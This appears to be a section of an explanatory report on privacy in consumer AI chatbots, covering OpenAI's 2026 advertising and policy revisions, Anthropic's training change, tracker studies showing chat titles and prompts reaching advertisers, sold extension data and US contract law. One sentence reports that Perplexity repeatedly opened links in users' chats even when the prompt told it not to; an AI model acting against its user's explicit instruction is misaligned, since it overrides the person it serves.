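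OpenAI could settle part of the argument by comparing what it earns from similar users with personalization on and off, ideally with the setting assigned at random. It probably already has the data for some version of this comparison. If months of chat history add little revenue beyond what the current chat brings in, advertising gives OpenAI little reason to build profiles. If they add a lot, the critics are right about the incentive, whatever the company intends.

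Outside researchers could test whether the incentive has changed the product. They could open a few hundred Free accounts, switch half to the ad-free option and send the same messages from every account. After a few months they could request the stored data, as the volunteers in Dash and colleagues' study did. The results would support the critics if the accounts with ads had more memories about income or shopping, or if their replies more often steered the user toward buying something. All the accounts would have to stay within the ad-free option's lower message limits, so that they differed only in the ads.

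*Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT* (Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa, 2026) is a large-scale study of who sees ChatGPT's ads. Such studies can show which users get which ads, but not everything OpenAI has inferred about a user to choose those ads. Checking those inferences would take an auditor or regulator with access to OpenAI's systems.

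## How have the promises changed?

In the 2026 revisions of its US privacy policy, OpenAI kept its statement that it does not sell personal data, but in April it dropped its statement that it did not share data for advertising on other companies' sites. In 2025, Anthropic began training its models on consumer chats unless the user refused. Perplexity introduced ads and later gave them up.

### OpenAI's advertising principles

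OpenAI published its rules for ads on January 16, 2026, about three weeks before the first ad appeared in ChatGPT. In *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI executive Fidji Simo promised that the company would keep conversations private from advertisers and never sell them users' data. She also promised that ads would not influence ChatGPT's answers, and that users could turn off personalization and clear the data used for their ads. She added that OpenAI does not try to maximize the time people spend in ChatGPT.

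Simo said ads would start with logged-in American adults on the Free and Go plans. The ads would appear at the bottom of an answer, and OpenAI would choose them "based on your current conversation". When the test began on February 9, OpenAI explained in *Testing ads in ChatGPT* that it also matched ads to people's past chats and their reactions to earlier ads. Simo had mentioned personalization in January but hadn't told readers that it would use their old chats. The limit to logged-in users lasted until April.

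None of this broke the January principles, but someone who read Simo's post at the time could reasonably have expected each ad to be based on only one conversation.

OpenAI also updated its US privacy policy on February 9, according to Wigington Intelligence's security blog post *OpenAI's February 2026 Privacy Policy* (2026). In April, the policy still contained the statement about not sharing data.

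### The April 30 policy

WIRED's *OpenAI Enables Marketing Cookies by Default for Free ChatGPT Users* compares a copy of the policy from earlier in April with the version that replaced it on April 30. In one sentence of the old version, OpenAI denied selling personal data, sharing it for cross-context behavioral advertising, and processing it for targeted advertising, three practices that state privacy laws define. That sentence appears word for word in OpenAI's *Korea privacy policy* (2026), dated April 1.

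| | Before April 30 | From April 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Selling | "We don't 'sell' Personal Data" | "We don't 'sell' Personal Data" |
| Sharing for ads on other sites | OpenAI does not do this | OpenAI "may share limited data with select marketing partners", and users can opt out |
| Targeted advertising | OpenAI does not process data for this | OpenAI acknowledges that some state laws use this name for the new sharing |
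| Companies that help with marketing | "marketing service providers", which follow OpenAI's instructions | Also "select marketing partners who are not service providers" |
| Users under 18 | No separate rule, because the denial covered everyone | No sharing if OpenAI knows the user's age |

OpenAI could not have kept the old sentence once it worked with marketing partners that were not service providers, because giving them data for ads on other sites counts as sharing.

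The April policy also says that OpenAI receives purchase data from advertisers, which helps it measure the ads inside ChatGPT. PPC Land's *OpenAI's privacy policy now lets advertisers send purchase data* (2026) describes this as the first version of the policy to say so explicitly.

OpenAI emailed users about the new policy on April 30, the day it took effect. It told them it would now use cookies to promote its products on other websites, but would not give their conversations to marketing partners. WIRED then checked the new marketing setting on four accounts. It was on by default for the two free accounts and off for the two paid ones, Plus and Enterprise. Four accounts are a small sample, but the result makes commercial sense, because OpenAI wants to turn free users into subscribers. OpenAI gives the example of showing an ad for the Pro plan to someone on the Free plan.

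Users can turn the setting off under "Marketing Privacy" in ChatGPT's data controls. If they aren't logged in, the choice applies only to the browser they made it in, so someone who uses ChatGPT without an account on a phone and a laptop has to opt out on each.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Taya Christianson, told WIRED that its policy of not giving conversations to advertisers had not changed, which appears to be correct. Her claim that OpenAI had updated the text "to clarify how this works" is harder to accept, because OpenAI denied this kind of sharing in the old policy and describes it in the new one. Either OpenAI started the practice in April and the update was a reversal, or it started earlier and the old statement was false. In the email, OpenAI said it would "now" use cookies this way, which suggests a reversal.

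At the same time, OpenAI removed another sentence from the policy, which had said that it did not process sensitive personal data to infer characteristics about people. The sentence was missing when WIRED opened the new policy on May 1. After WIRED asked about it, OpenAI called the removal an error and put a similar sentence back in a different paragraph. ConductAtlas recorded its return on May 2.

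The explanation is plausible, since OpenAI had rewritten the paragraph that contained the sentence. But as far as anyone outside the company knows, OpenAI noticed the omission only after a reporter asked about it. The restored sentence is also weaker than it sounds, because OpenAI's privacy policies don't explain which data it considers sensitive, as WIRED points out. And if a user types that she has diabetes, ChatGPT can save that as a memory without inferring anything.

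### After April

On May 18, OpenAI made opting out slightly easier. People who weren't logged in could now use a setting inside ChatGPT as well as a link on the website.

ConductAtlas was almost certainly wrong when it reported on June 9 that OpenAI had made a more serious change by removing the sentence telling Free and Go users how to control personalized ads. ConductAtlas's current version history marks the entry for that day "No material change detected".

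The cause seems to be the same confusion between regional editions that produced the tracker's false alarm in May. In a comparison from May 11, ConductAtlas used OpenAI's general policy of April 28 as the old text and its US policy of April 30 as the new one. The same few sentences about ads seemed to vanish whenever the tracker switched from the US edition to the general one, and to return when it switched back. Judging by the number of sentences added and removed, they seemed to vanish four times between early May and mid-June. Conversely, an entry for June 12 presents personalized ads and purchase data from advertisers as new disclosures, but OpenAI had already disclosed both in its US policy of May 18.

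These errors matter because people quote such records. On June 12, ConductAtlas published an article saying that OpenAI had removed its ad controls. *OpenAI Privacy Policy* (2026), ConductAtlas' record of the April change, still recommended that article in November. The April record is more reliable, because WIRED independently made the same comparison.

According to ConductAtlas, OpenAI now explicitly states in its US policy of September 10 that it collects the ads history and interests of Free and Go users, which it had previously described in more general terms. The practice itself was older. OpenAI's February announcement of the ad test included a picture of a settings screen with entries for a user's ad history and interests, so an attentive user could have learned about the practice seven months before the policy made it explicit.

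### Anthropic begins training on consumer chats

Anthropic's August 2025 change was about training on user data, not selling it. Training uses text to adjust a model so that later versions perform better. Until then, Anthropic had told users of its consumer plans that it would not train on their chats by default. It made exceptions for people who opted in or sent feedback on an answer. Tao, Pan and colleagues (2025) note in *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* that chats flagged by Anthropic's safety team were also an exception.

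On August 28, 2025, Anthropic announced that it would train on chats and coding sessions from its Free, Pro and Max plans unless the user refused. The main terms changed as follows:

| | Old rule | New rule |
|---|---|---|
| Training on consumer chats | No, with limited exceptions | Yes, unless the user turns it off |
| Retention period | 30 days | Five years if the user allows training, otherwise 30 days |
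| Old chats | Not used by default | Used only if the user resumes them |
| Business and API customers | Under separate terms | No change |

New users chose whether to allow training when they signed up. Existing users saw a pop-up window with a large "Accept" button and, below it, a smaller switch that allowed training and was already on. They could postpone the decision at first, but had to choose by September 28 to keep using Claude. Anthropic later moved the deadline to October 8.

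Anthropic said this gave users a choice, which was true, but the design favored agreeing. Anyone who clicked the large button without reading would have agreed to training and to five years of storage. Few people change such settings afterward. Tao and colleagues cite a survey of 211 chatbot users in which only 7% had opted out of training. The survey wasn't about Anthropic's pop-up, and people may refuse more often when asked directly than when they have to search through their settings.

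Anthropic treated old chats more carefully. If a user had last discussed her divorce in a chat in July 2025, Anthropic could not train on that chat unless she continued it, say in November, with the training setting on. Many people probably didn't realize that continuing an old chat could have this effect. They could turn the setting off later, but this would not remove their words from a model that Anthropic had already trained.

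In the same announcement, Anthropic repeated that it did not sell users' data to third parties, and nothing in the change contradicts this. But the change affects privacy indirectly, because keeping a chat for five years gives a hacker, a court or a future owner of the company much longer to obtain it. A model can also sometimes reproduce personal information from its training data. Tao and colleagues found providers that mention this risk in their own policies. Anthropic said it would use automated tools to filter or obscure sensitive data, which should reduce the risk but not remove it.

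Anthropic had been the exception among the six companies that King and colleagues reviewed, and some people may have chosen Claude for that reason.

### Perplexity and Mistral

Perplexity, whose chatbot answers questions by searching the web, has changed its position on ads twice. In early 2024 it told visitors to its website that search should be free from the influence of advertising. That November it began testing ads in the United States as sponsored follow-up questions. In April 2025 its chief executive, Aravind Srinivas, told the technology podcast TBPN that Perplexity's planned web browser would help it learn more about users and show them more relevant ads. By the end of that year, Perplexity was phasing out its ads.

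A company can also reverse itself in its users' favor, as Perplexity did. But Perplexity's current position gives users only limited reassurance, because the company held much the same position before it introduced ads. Anthropic's promise to keep Claude free of ads warrants the same caution.

The French company Mistral appears to have reversed its promise most completely. Tao and colleagues found that an early version of its privacy policy said "Mistral AI does not collect private or customer data". In December 2023, Mistral replaced this with a description of the data it did collect. The change coincided with a product launch, which makes it less damning. Mistral had started by releasing models for other people to run on their own computers, and a company that does only this has few customer conversations to collect.

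Some of Mistral's smaller edits are more troubling. It first said it used "best practices" to filter personal data out of its training material, then changed this to "good practices". It also promised to make commercially reasonable efforts to de-identify certain user data before training on them, but deleted the promise in May 2025. Few users would notice such edits unless they compared the two versions sentence by sentence.

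### What leads companies to revise their policies?

Tao and colleagues made this kind of comparison for 11 AI providers in five countries: OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google and Meta in the United States; DeepSeek, ByteDance and Alibaba in China; Mistral in France; Cohere in Canada; and AI21 Labs in Israel. Using the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, they collected 74 versions of the providers' privacy policies up to August 2025. For Google and Meta, they used documents about AI services instead of the main policies, which cover everything those companies do.

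OpenAI accounts for 22 of the 74 versions, dated from February 2021 to June 2025, or about one every two and a half months. Anthropic has 13, Mistral 12 and xAI nine.

The researchers split each policy into sentences and compared it with the previous version. Their program ignored identical sentences and matched each remaining old sentence with the most similar new one. If the pair's similarity score was above 0.5, the program counted it as a modification. Otherwise, it counted the old sentence as deleted. It counted any leftover new sentences as additions. This produced 3,463 edits, or roughly 53 per revision. Two of the researchers then sorted the edits by topic and agreed on 92.8% of them before discussing the rest.

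Most of the edits were additions. The largest group concerned what data the companies collect and use themselves. Sections for particular regions or audiences, such as Californians or children, also changed often. The policies averaged 3,346 words, about 54% more than the 2019 average for ordinary software. They had also become harder to read since 2023, although the share of sentences with vague words such as "might" or "sometimes" had fallen from 81% to 75%.

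To find out what prompted the revisions, the researchers compared their dates with those of 18 events, including product launches and regulatory actions. Companies often updated their policies when they launched a product, but took longer to respond to regulators. OpenAI added explanations of its legal basis and of model training a month after Italy temporarily banned ChatGPT in March 2023. xAI added a section for Europeans nearly three months after Ireland's data protection authority went to court over the use of posts on X to train Grok. A 2023 American executive order on AI had little visible effect, perhaps because it mostly concerned federal agencies.

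Tao and colleagues stress that these are correlations. Product launches and policy updates are so frequent that some would coincide by chance. But the events of 2026 fit the pattern. OpenAI revised its policy on the day it began testing ads, and again on the day it told users about marketing cookies. In both cases, the company seems to have made a business decision and then changed the policy to allow it.

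The edit counts can't show whether users gained or lost protection, because the researchers sorted edits by topic rather than by whom they favored. Some edits clearly helped users. In one early revision, OpenAI added "only" to its sentence about outside companies, so that they could store personal information only in the course of their work for OpenAI. The word is still in the April 2026 policy, but the restriction does not apply to the new marketing partners.

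### How much notice did users have?

OpenAI and Anthropic announced their main changes, but the amount of warning varied:

| Change | Warning | How users could refuse |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI puts ads in ChatGPT (February 2026) | 24 days | Pay for a plan without ads, or accept fewer free messages |
| OpenAI shares data to market its own products (April 2026) | None; the email came on the day the policy took effect | Opt out in settings |
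| Anthropic trains on consumer chats (2025) | 31 days, later extended to 41 | Turn off a switch |

Of the changes in the table, only OpenAI's sends data to outside companies, and it came with the least warning. OpenAI also gave itself more freedom with old data than Anthropic did. Anthropic exempted old chats from its change unless users resumed them, but OpenAI's April policy contains no exemption for email addresses that people supplied while the company was still denying that it shared data for advertising.

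OpenAI and Anthropic have both kept the literal promise not to sell personal data, and OpenAI has not weakened its written promise to keep conversations from advertisers. But OpenAI gave up a related promise about sharing, and Anthropic gave up one about training. A user who checked only whether the word "sell" was still in the policy would have missed both changes.

Opting out late also has limited value. If a free user turned off OpenAI's marketing setting in June, that should have stopped further sharing from her account, but OpenAI's partners could already have received her identifiers in May.

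## Do the services keep conversations from third parties in practice?

AI chat services do not reliably keep conversations from third parties. In the spring of 2026, three research teams recorded the data that AI chat services sent to other companies. Each team found services passing on chat titles or chat addresses, and some services also passed on the user's own words. Most of this probably happened because the services installed ordinary web trackers without adapting them to a chatbot. None of the teams found a large provider selling chats, but their methods could not have detected a private sale.

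### How a tracker built for shops picks up a chat

Google, Meta and other companies designed their trackers for ordinary websites, where a page's title and address describe something the site's owner has published. On many chatbots, the page's title is the chat's title, so the trackers report what the user asked about.

Suppose Mira asks a chatbot about a lump under her arm. The service answers, names the chat "Lump under left arm" and shows that name in her browser tab. Mira looks at another chat and then clicks back to this one. Her browser doesn't load a new page, but the title and address change, so the Google Analytics script on the site counts a page view. The script looks up the title and address and sends both to Google in one request. Here are its main fields, next to the same request from a shop:

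| Field | From a shop | From the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Page title ("dt") | Men's Running Shoes | Lump under left arm |
| Page address ("dl") | The address of the shoe page | The address of Mira's chat, including its ID |
| Cookie ID | The shopper's browser | Mira's browser |

The request doesn't include Mira's prompt or the answer, but the title reveals the subject. If the chatbot also sent Google her email address when she signed up, Google may be able to use the cookie ID to link the subject to a named person.

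In *Penny for Your Prompts*, Bekos, Tsouvalas and colleagues (2027) traced these steps with a modified browser that logs every command a script runs. They ran separate sessions on nine services for sending a prompt, opening an old chat, deleting a chat, scrolling and clicking an unrelated button. Six services leaked the chat's title or the prompt as soon as the user sent a message. All nine leaked the title when the user opened an existing chat, because the service had finished writing it by then. A test that stops after the first answer will therefore miss some leaks.

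Some trackers collect more than the title. Microsoft Clarity, a session replay tool, records what appears on a page so that the site's owner can later watch how visitors used it, and on a chatbot the page includes the conversation. You.com put the user's prompt in the page address, so Google's advertising script sent Google the whole prompt along with the address. On Manus, a chatbot that carries out tasks, the analytics tool Amplitude recorded the text of whatever the user clicked, including chat titles in the sidebar.

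### One prompt on 20 chatbots

In April 2026, Jazlan and colleagues opened a new account on each of 20 chatbots, typed "pregnancy test near me" and recorded what Chrome sent until the answer was complete. They searched the recordings for the prompt, the chat's title and web address, and the account holder's name and email address, including hashed and encoded versions.

Of the 20 services, 17 contacted at least one outside company. The exceptions were Gemini, Meta AI and Duck.ai, a chatbot from the search company DuckDuckGo. This is less reassuring for Gemini and Meta AI because Google and Meta run two of the largest tracking networks themselves. For example, Gemini sent its page title to Google Analytics, but the researchers didn't count this as third-party exposure because Google owns both.

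Fifteen chatbots sent a chat's address or ID to advertising, analytics or social media companies. This count appears to include Gemini, which contacted only Google's own domains, so 14 may be the better figure.

The most serious leaks came from three smaller services, Genspark, SeaArt and ChatOn, which sent readable conversation text to Microsoft through Clarity. Microsoft received the exact prompt and parts of the reply, such as ChatOn's advice that pharmacies like CVS carry home pregnancy tests. All three name some outside recipients in their privacy policies but leave out Clarity. Genspark also sent the whole prompt to Google Maps to draw a map of nearby places.

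### Two prompts on 42 services

Bekos and colleagues tested more services and used each for longer. Working from the eastern United States between May 6 and May 20, they examined 25 general chatbots and 17 services for education, health or legal questions. They accepted every cookie request, sent two prompts in separate chats and then switched between the chats. They asked the general chatbots about the weather and finding a dentist, and the specialized services about more sensitive matters, such as anxiety medication or immigration status.

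| | General chatbots | Specialized services | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tested | 25 | 17 | 42 |
| Sent chat titles to trackers | 13 | 8 | 21 |
| Sent the exact prompt to trackers | 4 | 5 | 9 |

ChatGPT, Grok, DeepSeek and Character.AI were among the 13 general chatbots that sent titles. The four that sent exact prompts were Kimi, You.com, Writesonic and ZenoChat. You.com sent the most requests of these four, with an average of 92 to Google containing the prompt for each prompt a user submitted.

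Eleven of the 13 also sent the user's email address to a tracking company, sometimes in hashed form, and eight sent both the address and conversation data to the same company. ChatGPT wasn't one of the eight, because it sent the email address to Google and the conversation title to Meta. This was more common among the specialized services, where seven of the eight that leaked titles also sent the email address to the company that received the title. AI Lawyer put the title and the address in a single request each to Meta and ByteDance, TikTok's developer.

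Several of the services that leaked conversation data state in their privacy policies that they do not sell user data or share it for targeted advertising. Bekos and colleagues, who don't name these services, suggest that the companies may not fully understand what the trackers collect beyond what the companies configured themselves. This seems likely for a small company that pasted in a standard script, but it is a weaker excuse for a large one, which can check what the trackers collect with a browser's developer tools.

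The paper's reviewers raised concerns about the small number of sessions. This matters for comparisons, such as the tentative finding that Gmail users' chats leaked more often, but less for whether a leak exists, because a title found in a request to Meta reached Meta at least that time.

### Nine large services, on the web and on phones

IMDEA Networks, a research institute in Madrid, published its first results on ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Perplexity in May, in a web report called LeakyLM. The full paper by Oliveira and colleagues followed in September and added Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, DeepSeek and Mistral's Le Chat. *6 of 9 AI chatbots pass chat titles or links to trackers* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the researchers ran the paper's tests in Spain in May, using health-related prompts. They tested all nine websites and the eight available Android apps, with different cookie choices and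 with guest, free and paid accounts.

The Madrid team found 44 outside organizations and at least one advertising or tracking service on every chatbot. Jazlan and colleagues' figure of 17 out of 20 differs partly because the Madrid team counted Google Analytics as a third party even on Google's own Gemini. Six of the nine websites and three of the eight apps disclosed chat addresses, titles, prompts or screenshots.

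Zahn reports in *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok* that chat addresses were the most common leak. Five websites sent them, and Cornelißen (2026) reports in *KI-Chats geben Gesprächsdaten an Tracker weiter* that three of the five did so even without the user's consent to cookies.

Some of the phone apps also leaked data to third parties. Perplexity's app sent the text that users typed to Wingify, which helps companies test versions of their products. Two other apps sent data that wasn't from conversations. Claude's app sent location coordinates and a device ID to Sift Science, a fraud-detection company, and Copilot's app sent the phone's advertising ID to Adjust, which measures how well mobile advertising works.

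Taken together, the three projects give this picture of the main services in spring 2026:

| Service | Most revealing conversation data found leaving | Recipient | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok | Screenshot and latest prompt, if the user shared the chat | Google, Meta and TikTok | Zahn |
| Perplexity | Text typed into the Android app | Wingify | Zahn |
| ChatGPT | Chat title | Google in one test, Meta in another | LeakyLM, Bekos and colleagues |
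| DeepSeek | Chat title | ByteDance | Bekos and colleagues |
| Le Chat | Chat title | Advertising or analytics companies | Zahn |
| Claude | Chat title | Intercom, a customer-support company | Jazlan and colleagues |
| Gemini | Chat title | Google itself | Jazlan and colleagues |
| Copilot | Chat address | Possibly only Microsoft's own Bing | Jazlan and colleagues |
| Meta AI | None | None | Jazlan and colleagues |

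The recipients matter as much as the data. Intercom, a contractor that supplies the help window on Claude's website, has less use for a chat title than Meta or TikTok, which make their money by matching people to ads. Intercom still received more than it needed. The Madrid team found that Claude's site sent it the current chat's URL and the user's email address about every two minutes, even if the user never opened the help window.

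On April 30, OpenAI told users by email that it would not give their conversations to marketing partners. Within three weeks, Bekos and colleagues saw ChatGPT send a chat title to Meta. OpenAI could answer that a title isn't a conversation, or that it never meant to send titles, which would be quite believable given how these trackers work. Either way, Meta would have received the same information about a user like Mira.

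### What can someone do with a chat's address?

A tracking company that receives a chat's web address can read the whole conversation if the address works for anyone. If only the account holder can open it, the company still learns that a certain browser visited that chat, and perhaps when.

By default, only the owner of a ChatGPT or Claude chat can open it from its address. Grok chats were open to anyone with the address unless the user restricted them, and so were Perplexity chats by people without an account. Grok was the worst case because it sent the addresses of its chats to Google, Meta and TikTok, which could have opened them. On all nine services, anyone with the link can read a chat that its owner has deliberately shared. Cornelißen reports that nine outside companies had trackers on those sharing pages and could see the whole conversation.

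The Madrid researchers acknowledge that there is no evidence that any of these companies read the chats. They planted test links in Grok conversations to see whether anyone would follow them. Over the following hours and days, the links received 70 visits from 70 IP addresses in 14 countries. Something had evidently read enough of the conversations to find the links, but an IP address doesn't identify who was behind a visit. The visitors could have been xAI's own software, search engine crawlers or somebody else's bots. Perplexity itself repeatedly opened test links in its users' chats, even when instructed not to in the prompt.

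ndurner, in a blog post also titled *LeakyLM*, argues that the Madrid team framed its May report more dramatically than the evidence allowed. On this view, only Grok and some Perplexity settings exposed conversations. ChatGPT and Claude had a narrower problem, which was that they sent out addresses, titles, cookies and email addresses.

The criticism is right that a recipient could not have used a ChatGPT or Claude address to read a private chat, though "leaking your conversations" suggests otherwise. But titles are a more serious problem than the criticism implies, because a title summarizes what the user said and the recipient can read it without opening anything. The Madrid team did call its findings preliminary, on the website and in IMDEA's announcement, *Your conversations with AI may not be as private as you think* (2026).

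### Do private modes and cookie settings help?

Jazlan and colleagues repeated their test in the private or temporary modes of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok, Perplexity, Qwen and Mistral. They found no conversation data and no names, email addresses or other identity data going to any third party. The only outside companies still in contact with the services were Google, the monitoring company Datadog and the map company Mapbox.

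Their project page also shows connections between chatbots and outside domains falling from 178 to 13 in private mode, but this comparison exaggerates the mode's effect. The 178 connections come from all 20 chatbots, including SeaArt and Genspark, which use many trackers, while the 13 come from only the seven chatbots that offer a private mode. The absence of any leaked content is the stronger result.

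The Madrid team's LeakyLM reached a different conclusion, warning users that they were exposed whether or not they had used "private or incognito mode". It doesn't give separate results for private chats, so this warning is hard to check against the other study. The two may disagree partly because Jazlan and colleagues started recording when the private chat began, so they missed anything the site sent while the user was signing in or viewing the normal start page. They also sent only one prompt per service. Private mode probably protects what users type into it, but trackers may already have identified them before they switched it on.

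The providers have not promised this protection, either. The notices users see when they open a private chat mostly cover how long the provider keeps the chat and whether it uses the chat for training. A provider could add trackers to its private mode without contradicting those statements.

Refusing cookies is less dependable. In the full Madrid study, 80.8% of third-party services stayed active after the user refused optional cookies, according to Rijo. The figure counts services that were still in contact, whatever they received. A more useful number comes from Cornelißen, who reports that trackers went on collecting data after a refusal at four of the nine chatbots. The May report shows how much this varied:

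| Service | What refusing cookies stopped | What continued |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | The Meta Pixel, Datadog and forwarding to 11 marketing and analytics services | Chat addresses and email addresses to Intercom |
| Grok | Trackers from Meta and TikTok | Chat titles and addresses to Google Analytics |
| ChatGPT | Nothing that affected the title leak | Chat titles and addresses to Google Analytics, for free users who were signed in |

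An ad blocker can't stop Claude's forwarding, because the browser never contacts the companies that receive the data. When a user accepts all cookies, the browser sends usage data to Anthropic, whose servers can then pass it on to Meta, LinkedIn, TikTok and others. The researchers could not observe this directly, but inferred it from a settings file that Anthropic's site loads into the browser. The same file excludes chat titles from the data for Meta but allows email addresses. So Anthropic had considered titles when it set up its advertising tools, even though its help window was sending them to Intercom.

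xAI used a similar arrangement for Grok without that exclusion. After a user had sent three messages in a session, Grok's site reported the chat's title and address to a server that relayed them to Meta and TikTok. This is harder to put down to a tracker's default settings, since someone had to create the three-message trigger. They may still have wanted only to count active users and not noticed what else the report contained.

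Paying for a subscription made no clear difference across the nine services, although ChatGPT's free plans were an exception in the May report. None of the three studies examined the versions that providers sell to large businesses.

### Which leaks have the companies fixed?

Before submitting their paper, Bekos and colleagues confirmed that ChatGPT and Grok had removed the trackers that were collecting conversation data on their websites. They don't say what prompted the removals, and they list the two companies separately from those they notified. By then the Madrid team had published its findings about both chatbots, and users had sued OpenAI over its trackers, so either could have contributed.

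Perplexity stopped sending chat addresses to Meta on April 3, three days after a lawsuit over its trackers and a month before LeakyLM appeared. The Madrid researchers say their work did not prompt the change.

The other services have done less. Bekos and colleagues notified the rest of the 21 services that had leaked titles. Four replied that they had passed the report to the right team, and two only confirmed receipt. Only one, TheLawGPT, fixed the problem. It did so by changing a tracker's settings, which suggests that the repair is often easy. Jazlan and colleagues recommend keeping prompt text out of page titles, removing chat IDs from the addresses that trackers report, and keeping session replay off pages that show conversations.

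The Madrid team told xAI about Grok's problems on April 17 and had received no reply by September. On September 10, Grok's chat links were still open to anyone by default. Removing the trackers lowered the risk because fewer companies now receive the links, but it did nothing about links already sent.

All of these results come from tests run over a few weeks in spring. A provider can add a tracker in an afternoon, and nobody outside the company would know until someone repeated the tests.

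### Have AI chats been sold?

Yes. The known sellers of AI conversations are makers of browser extensions, the small programs people add to Chrome and similar browsers. In December 2025, the security company Koi reported that extensions advertised as privacy tools had captured and sold the AI conversations of eight million users. The report, cited by Bekos and colleagues, covered ten AI services. One of the extensions came from Urban VPN, whose product is supposed to hide people's internet activity.

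A browser extension with permission to read web pages can copy prompts and answers from the page. The chat provider isn't involved and may not be able to tell. Encryption between the browser and the provider doesn't prevent this, because the extension reads the text at the user's end. Private mode may not prevent it either, since the conversation still appears on the page. OpenAI or Anthropic could therefore keep its promise not to sell user data while a data broker bought the same conversations from someone else.

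Browser extensions that add an AI assistant carry a related risk. Vekaria and colleagues audited nine of them in 2025. According to a summary by Jazlan and colleagues, who include two members of the audit team, some of the extensions shared web page content, prompts and identifiers with outside trackers. The audit did not show that anyone had paid for the data.

No public evidence shows that a large AI provider has sold conversations for money. *New study maps the privacy gap in consumer AI*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, describes a separate review of consumer chatbots that likewise found "structural opacity" and no "landscape of abuse". Large providers also have a commercial reason not to sell chats, since the chats are valuable for training models and choosing ads, and a buyer could pass copies to a competitor.

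Researchers have shown that ChatGPT and Grok disclosed conversation data to advertising companies. Network recordings can't show whether this counted as a sale under California law.

The recordings also could not reveal a bulk sale, because all three teams watched data leaving a user's browser or phone. If a provider copied a million chats from its own database and sent them to a broker, users' devices would show nothing unusual. Evidence would have to come from another source, such as a former employee, documents in a lawsuit or a broker offering the chats to customers. Koi's report shows that this kind of data has buyers, so a large sale would have a fair chance of being discovered eventually, though perhaps years later.

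## Can a user enforce the promise in court?

A user can sue a chatbot provider for breaking its promise not to sell her data, but she would probably win little or nothing with an ordinary breach-of-contract claim. Users who have sued OpenAI and Perplexity over trackers rely mainly on wiretapping laws, which set damages of thousands of dollars per person. As far as public reports show, no judge or jury had decided by early December 2026 whether either company broke those laws.

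Under the California Consumer Privacy Act, which defines selling, individuals can sue over certain data breaches, but only public authorities can act against an unlawful sale. A user who wants to sue over a sale therefore needs another legal basis, and the obvious one is the provider's promise not to sell.

### Is a privacy policy a contract?

Early courts tended not to enforce privacy promises. After the September 11, 2001 attacks, Northwest Airlines gave NASA passenger records, including names, addresses and credit card numbers, for research on airline security. Northwest had told customers on its website that it passed on only what hotels, car rental agencies and similar companies needed for the trip. In 2004 a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed the passengers' lawsuit. He held that the privacy statement was a general statement of policy rather than a contract, and added that the passengers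 hadn't claimed to have read it.

Later courts have been more willing to enforce a privacy policy, especially when the user accepted terms of service that refer to it. In 2019 Vince Chhabria, a federal judge in San Francisco, let Facebook users sue for breach of contract over data that had reached the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica and other outsiders. He treated Facebook's data policy as part of the agreement.

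A provider can draft its terms to keep its privacy policy out of the contract. In its 2024 terms of use, OpenAI called its privacy policy important but said it was not part of the terms. A user suing OpenAI under such terms would have to argue that either the policy or the help page with the words "we never sell user data" is itself a contract.

The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, publishes influential summaries of American law. Oren Bar-Gill, Omri Ben-Shahar and Florencia Marotta-Wurgler, the law professors who drafted its Restatement of Consumer Contracts, collected court decisions about privacy policies and counted the outcomes. They concluded that most courts treat the policies as contract terms and that support for this view was growing. In 2019 Gregory Klass of Georgetown University reviewed the same decisions and could not reproduce the result. He found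 fewer relevant cases, a smaller share that treated the policies as contract terms, and little sign of a trend.

Such counts are hard to interpret because companies also call a privacy policy an agreement when that helps their case. A court's ruling that a user agreed to let a company collect her data doesn't show that she could have enforced the company's promises.

### What the rest of the small print does

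Even if a court accepts that the policy is a contract, the provider has normally reserved the right to change it. But in 2007 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, held that a phone company could not bind a customer to new terms just by posting them on its website. The court reasoned that customers don't have to keep checking a contract for changes.

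OpenAI emailed users when it changed its policy on April 30, so anyone who kept using ChatGPT has probably accepted the new rules for later data. It is less clear whether the new rules also cover data users had already supplied. A Texas judge considered a similar question in 2009, when customers sued the video rental chain Blockbuster for reporting their film choices to Facebook. Blockbuster wanted to move the dispute to private arbitration, but the judge refused to enforce the arbitration clause. Blockbuster had reserved the right to change its terms at any time, and nothing stopped it from applying a change to past events, so the judge found that it had not really committed itself to anything.

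That reasoning helped Blockbuster's customers, but it could hurt someone trying to enforce a privacy policy, because the company could argue that a promise it was free to rewrite was never binding.

Arbitration clauses are another obstacle. They replace the judge and jury with a private decision-maker, and they usually also bar class actions, in which a few people sue on behalf of many. Without a class action, hardly anyone will hire a lawyer over a claim worth a few dollars. The Supreme Court made class-action bans much easier to enforce in 2011. OpenAI's 2024 terms included both an arbitration requirement and a class-action ban, and gave new users 30 days to opt out.

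Law firms that defend companies openly recommend arbitration clauses. Duane Morris' *First Circuit Affirms Summary Judgment For Media Company In VPPA Class Action*, which concerns a video privacy law, advises businesses to add or update them "to deter class actions". It also suggests rewriting privacy policies to connect data sent to vendors with services the user asked for.

Users' lawyers have responded with mass arbitration, in which they file thousands of individual claims at once and the company has to pay fees on each. But this can fail too. Duane Morris describes a case in which customers of the retailer Kohl's wanted arbitration, but the arbitration body closed their files because Kohl's had not registered with it. The Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court in Chicago, held that a judge could not order the arbitration to go ahead.

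Courts sometimes refuse to enforce the clauses. In August 2026 a California judge refused to send a Grok user's privacy suit to Texas, where xAI's terms required such suits to take place. According to Law360's *XAI Can't Send Grok User's Privacy Suit To Texas, Judge Says*, the judge found that Grok's sign-up and chat screens didn't give reasonably conspicuous notice of those terms. Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed* reports that Microsoft also failed to force ChatGPT users' competition claims into arbitration, though the judge threw out their antitrust claim for other reasons.

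### What harm can a user prove?

People can sue in federal court only if they have suffered a concrete harm. The leading case is *TransUnion v. Ramirez*, which the Supreme Court decided in 2021. The credit bureau TransUnion had wrongly marked 8,185 people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and other criminals. The Court ruled that only the 1,853 people whose reports TransUnion had sent to outside businesses could recover damages for the false alerts, because the errors about the other 6,332 had stayed in the company's files.

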